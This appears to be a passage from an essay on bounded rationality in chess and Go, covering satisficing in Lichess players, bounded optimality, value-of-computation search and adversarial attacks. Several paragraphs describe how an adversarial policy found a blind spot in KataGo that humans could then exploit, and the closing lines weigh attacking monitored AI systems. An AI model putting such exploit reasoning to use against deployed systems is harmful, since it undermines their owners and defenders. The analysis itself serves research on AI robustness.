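Suppose a position has three winning moves, X, Y and Z, and a player's estimates of their values have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The satisficer's standard is 1 below the true value of a win. If X becomes more complex and the standard deviation of its errors doubles, the satisficer rejects X more often and moves on to the others. The maximizer picks X more often, because the noisiest of several equal options is the most likely to look best.

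| Player | Chance of playing X | Chance of playing Y or Z (each) |
|---|---|---|
| Either, before the change | 33% | 33% |
| Satisficer, after the change | 28% | 36% |
| Maximizer, after the change | 40% | 30% |

Salant and Spenkuch looked for this pattern in about 227 million decisions by some 237,000 experienced players on Lichess. They used only positions with six or fewer pieces, which tablebases cover. They measured a move's complexity by the number of moves to checkmate with best play, and by the number of replies it left the opponent. In a separate experiment with nearly 4,000 online players, people judged moves less accurately when either number was higher.

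When one winning move became more complex, players chose the other winning moves more often, as satisficing predicts. This also held when players had few moves to choose from and in games with long time limits. Among the 61,337 players with at least 1,000 decisions each, the researchers could statistically reject maximization for more than 80 percent.

The players took an average of 1.7 seconds over these moves, so most of the evidence concerns fast play. The test also assumes that a move's complexity does not affect whether the player considers it. A player who tends to notice simple wins first, and then picks the best of the moves noticed, could produce the same pattern without satisficing.

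The setting also favours satisficing, since the researchers treat all winning moves as equally valuable. A player who is sure of one winning move gains little by looking for another. The result therefore doesn't show that people stop at the first good move in a complicated middle game, where one good move can be much better than another.

*Complexity and Choice* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2022), an earlier version of the study, found large differences between titled and untitled players only when every winning move was complex. More time also reduced titled players' errors more than untitled players'. Skill and time seem to matter most when there is no easy move to stop at.

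AlphaZero is closer to the maximizer in this test. Its policy network largely determines which moves the search visits, and the program then compares them to choose one. People and programs both look at a small selection of moves, but they appear to stop for different reasons.

### The best program for a given machine

Simon's account describes how a limited player can choose, but neither it nor ordinary decision theory provides a measure of how well a player uses its limited means. The difficulty, as Frank (1994) explains in *Advances in Decision-Theoretic AI*, is that a full analysis of a decision can take unlimited time, so trying to make a very good decision can itself be a bad decision. Deciding how long to deliberate also takes time, as does deciding how long to spend on that, and so on without end.

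Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a way out in 1995, which they called bounded optimality. Their standard applies to the program, not to each decision. For a machine M, the ideal program is

l* = argmax over l in L(M) of V(Agent(l, M), E, U)

Here L(M) is the set of programs that M can run, Agent(l, M) is the behaviour of program l running on M, and E is the program's environment. U measures success, and V is the expected success in E. A bounded optimal program only has to do better on average than any other program M could run. It may do so with crude rules or by satisficing, and it need not calculate whether further computation is worthwhile.

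No major chess or Go program is known to be boundedly optimal, meaning the best possible program for its machine, and many demonstrably were not. Stockfish 13 was as strong as Stockfish 3 with about a thirty-second of the computation, so Stockfish 3 was not the best program for its machine. The same will be true of the current version if a later one beats it on equal hardware. Developers improve their programs by testing changes and keeping those that help, which is itself a limited search. They are therefore aiming for bounded optimality, but Simon's picture of search with fallible rules better describes how they work.

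The definition also depends on the environment. Rings of stones almost never arise in ordinary Go, so a program that used capacity on them might do slightly worse against ordinary opponents. But ignoring them is disastrous against players who know about them. The same KataGo network could therefore be close to the best for ordinary play and far from it when the environment includes such players.

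### Choosing which moves to examine

A program can also apply decision theory to individual steps of its search. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final choice, minus the loss from the time the computation takes. The statistician I. J. Good suggested this approach for chess in 1968, and Russell and Eric Wefald later tried it in Othello with encouraging results.

Suppose a program estimates that move A is worth 0.50 and move B is worth 0.40. Searching B further will change its estimate to either 0.60 or 0.20, with equal probability. Half the time the program will switch to B and gain 0.10, so the expected gain from the search is 0.05, ignoring the computation it takes. If searching A further would change its estimate to either 0.45 or 0.55, the expected gain is zero, because the program will play A in either case.

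Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, used this idea to criticize UCT, the standard form of MCTS before AlphaZero. UCT borrows its selection rule from the problem of a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler keeps the winnings from every pull, so pulling a bad machine loses money. But when a game program simulates moves, a bad move takes no more computation than a good one, and only the move it finally plays counts.

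Because of this difference, the slot-machine rule examines moves with low estimates too rarely and has no criterion for when to stop. An ideal program stops when no further computation is worth its cost. Hay and colleagues proved that the average number of computations it makes cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If knowing the best move for certain would raise the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and each simulation costs the equivalent of 0.001 percentage points, the program should run at most 5,000 simulations on average. It may occasionally need many more, because it can take a long time to determine which of two closely matched moves is better.

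They also showed that no rule that scores each move separately can always be ideal. In their example, a player has three options. The first pays −1.5 or 1.5 and the second 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability. The third pays a known amount. The player can pay 0.2 to learn what either of the first two pays. The table gives the average payoff, after costs, if the player makes the best choices from then on.

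| Known payoff of the third option | Check the first option first | Check the second option first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

The third option's payoff affects which option to check first, even though the third option doesn't need checking. Neither UCT nor AlphaZero's rule accounts for such effects. AlphaZero's rule scores a move using that move's results and prior, along with the visit counts.

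Much of this criticism still applies to AlphaZero's rule, which came later. The objective that Grill and colleagues derived for the rule rewards a high average value over all visits, which is close to the gambler's goal of doing well on every pull. In the three-move example, 24 of the first 32 visits go to B and none to C, although only visits to C could have improved the choice.

It makes sense to keep the standard rule deeper in the tree, because visits there serve to estimate a position's value and most of them should go to the strongest replies. Hay and colleagues also had no better method for those positions, so they changed only how the program divided its simulations among the moves at the root. Their program also stopped early when further simulations seemed to be worth too little, and saved the remaining ones for later moves. On a 9 × 9 Go board it won 64 percent of its games against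 the UCT version with 10,000 simulations per move, a lead of about 100 Elo points. The test does not separate the benefit of better selection from that of better timing.

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports that tree searches built on the same idea matched or beat the alternatives in two test environments. Danihelka and colleagues later added elimination rounds to MuZero that also treat the root as a choice of one final move. AlphaZero's success shows that a good network can compensate for an imperfect rule, but not that the rule allocates visits as well as possible.

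### What a weaker opponent meets

For players who always lose to an engine, it may not matter whether the engine plays perfectly. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), a study of human chess, relies on a version of this view when it measures people's moves against an engine's. It acknowledges that the engine's move may not be the best possible, but says that on average it is better than any a human player could conceive.

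A player rated 600 points below a program has an expected score of about 3 percent against it. Against a hypothetical player another 600 points stronger, that would fall to 0.1 percent. Few people would play enough games to notice the difference between the two opponents.

This view does not account for the wins against KataGo. The ring adversary, which beginners can beat, won 72 percent of its games even when KataGo used ten million visits per move. Such results contradict the common expectation that cycles, like the one in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo, become rarer as players get stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* cites Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) for this argument.

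A defender of the view can fairly reply that an ordinary weaker opponent would never have found the attack, since the researchers needed a great deal of computation and a copy of KataGo to practise against. But the difficulty of finding a weakness protects a program only until someone publishes it, and once this attack was known, Pelrine could carry it out without a computer.

KataGo therefore behaves like an optimizer against opponents who try to outplay it in the usual way, but not against one who knows how it errs. Simon's distinction is useful here. We can predict the result of an ordinary game just by knowing that KataGo aims to win and is very good at it, but we have to know something about its procedure to predict that it will leave a ring of stones to die.

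### Whether games are a special case

All these programs play under fixed rules, with a perfect simulator for practice and a clear winner. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, argue that this limits what we can learn from games. They call chess a stable world, in which nothing unexpected can happen because the pieces, the rules and the goal never change. Most human decisions involve what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where people know the rules only partly and can renegotiate or break them. Gigerenzer and Goldstein think that machine learning does better in stable worlds, while simple rules modelled on human judgement can match it under uncertainty.

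They give three examples. Short decision trees modelled on experts' reasoning can predict as accurately as random forests, a standard machine-learning method. A rule based on a single recent data point forecast flu-related doctor visits better than Google Flu Trends, which used 50 million search terms. A checklist devised by the historian Allan Lichtman predicted Donald Trump's win in 2016, when large data models favoured Hillary Clinton.

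The flu example is the most convincing because it is a direct comparison over many forecasts. The election example is weak, since one result can be luck, and Lichtman wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would win in 2024. The three cases show that complex models can fail when the world changes, but not how often simple rules do better.

Simon wrote in 1973 that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that even chess is not well structured because nobody can compute it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein answer that a game can be proved intractable only if it is well defined. They are right about the rules, but Simon's point is about the player, who has to act without knowing the value of the position. In the review *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, Bossaerts likewise treats hard computation as a source of uncertainty in its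 own right. He reports that people neither handle this uncertainty as decision theory prescribes nor simply avoid it.

The two kinds of uncertainty still differ for machines, because more computation can reduce a chess player's uncertainty but cannot supply the missing facts about next year's election. Self-play can also supply millions of chess games with reliable results. MuZero does without the rules during its search, but it still learned from games with exact scores. DeepSeek's failed attempt at tree search for language models also suggests that reliable scores matter, since nothing could reliably score an unfinished answer.

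Success in games is therefore weak evidence that the same methods will produce a capable agent elsewhere. Failures in games may tell us more about other systems. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* argues that KataGo should have been unusually hard to exploit, because it is far above human level and learned by playing against an opponent that was trying to beat it. If such a system has serious blind spots, many other systems probably do too.

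The argument is plausible, but Go also gave the attackers advantages. Their victim never changed, and they knew after each game whether the attack had worked. An attacker facing a system that its owner monitors and updates would have fewer attempts and less reliable feedback. The system's defenders would also lack a clear score, so they might not notice that it had failed.
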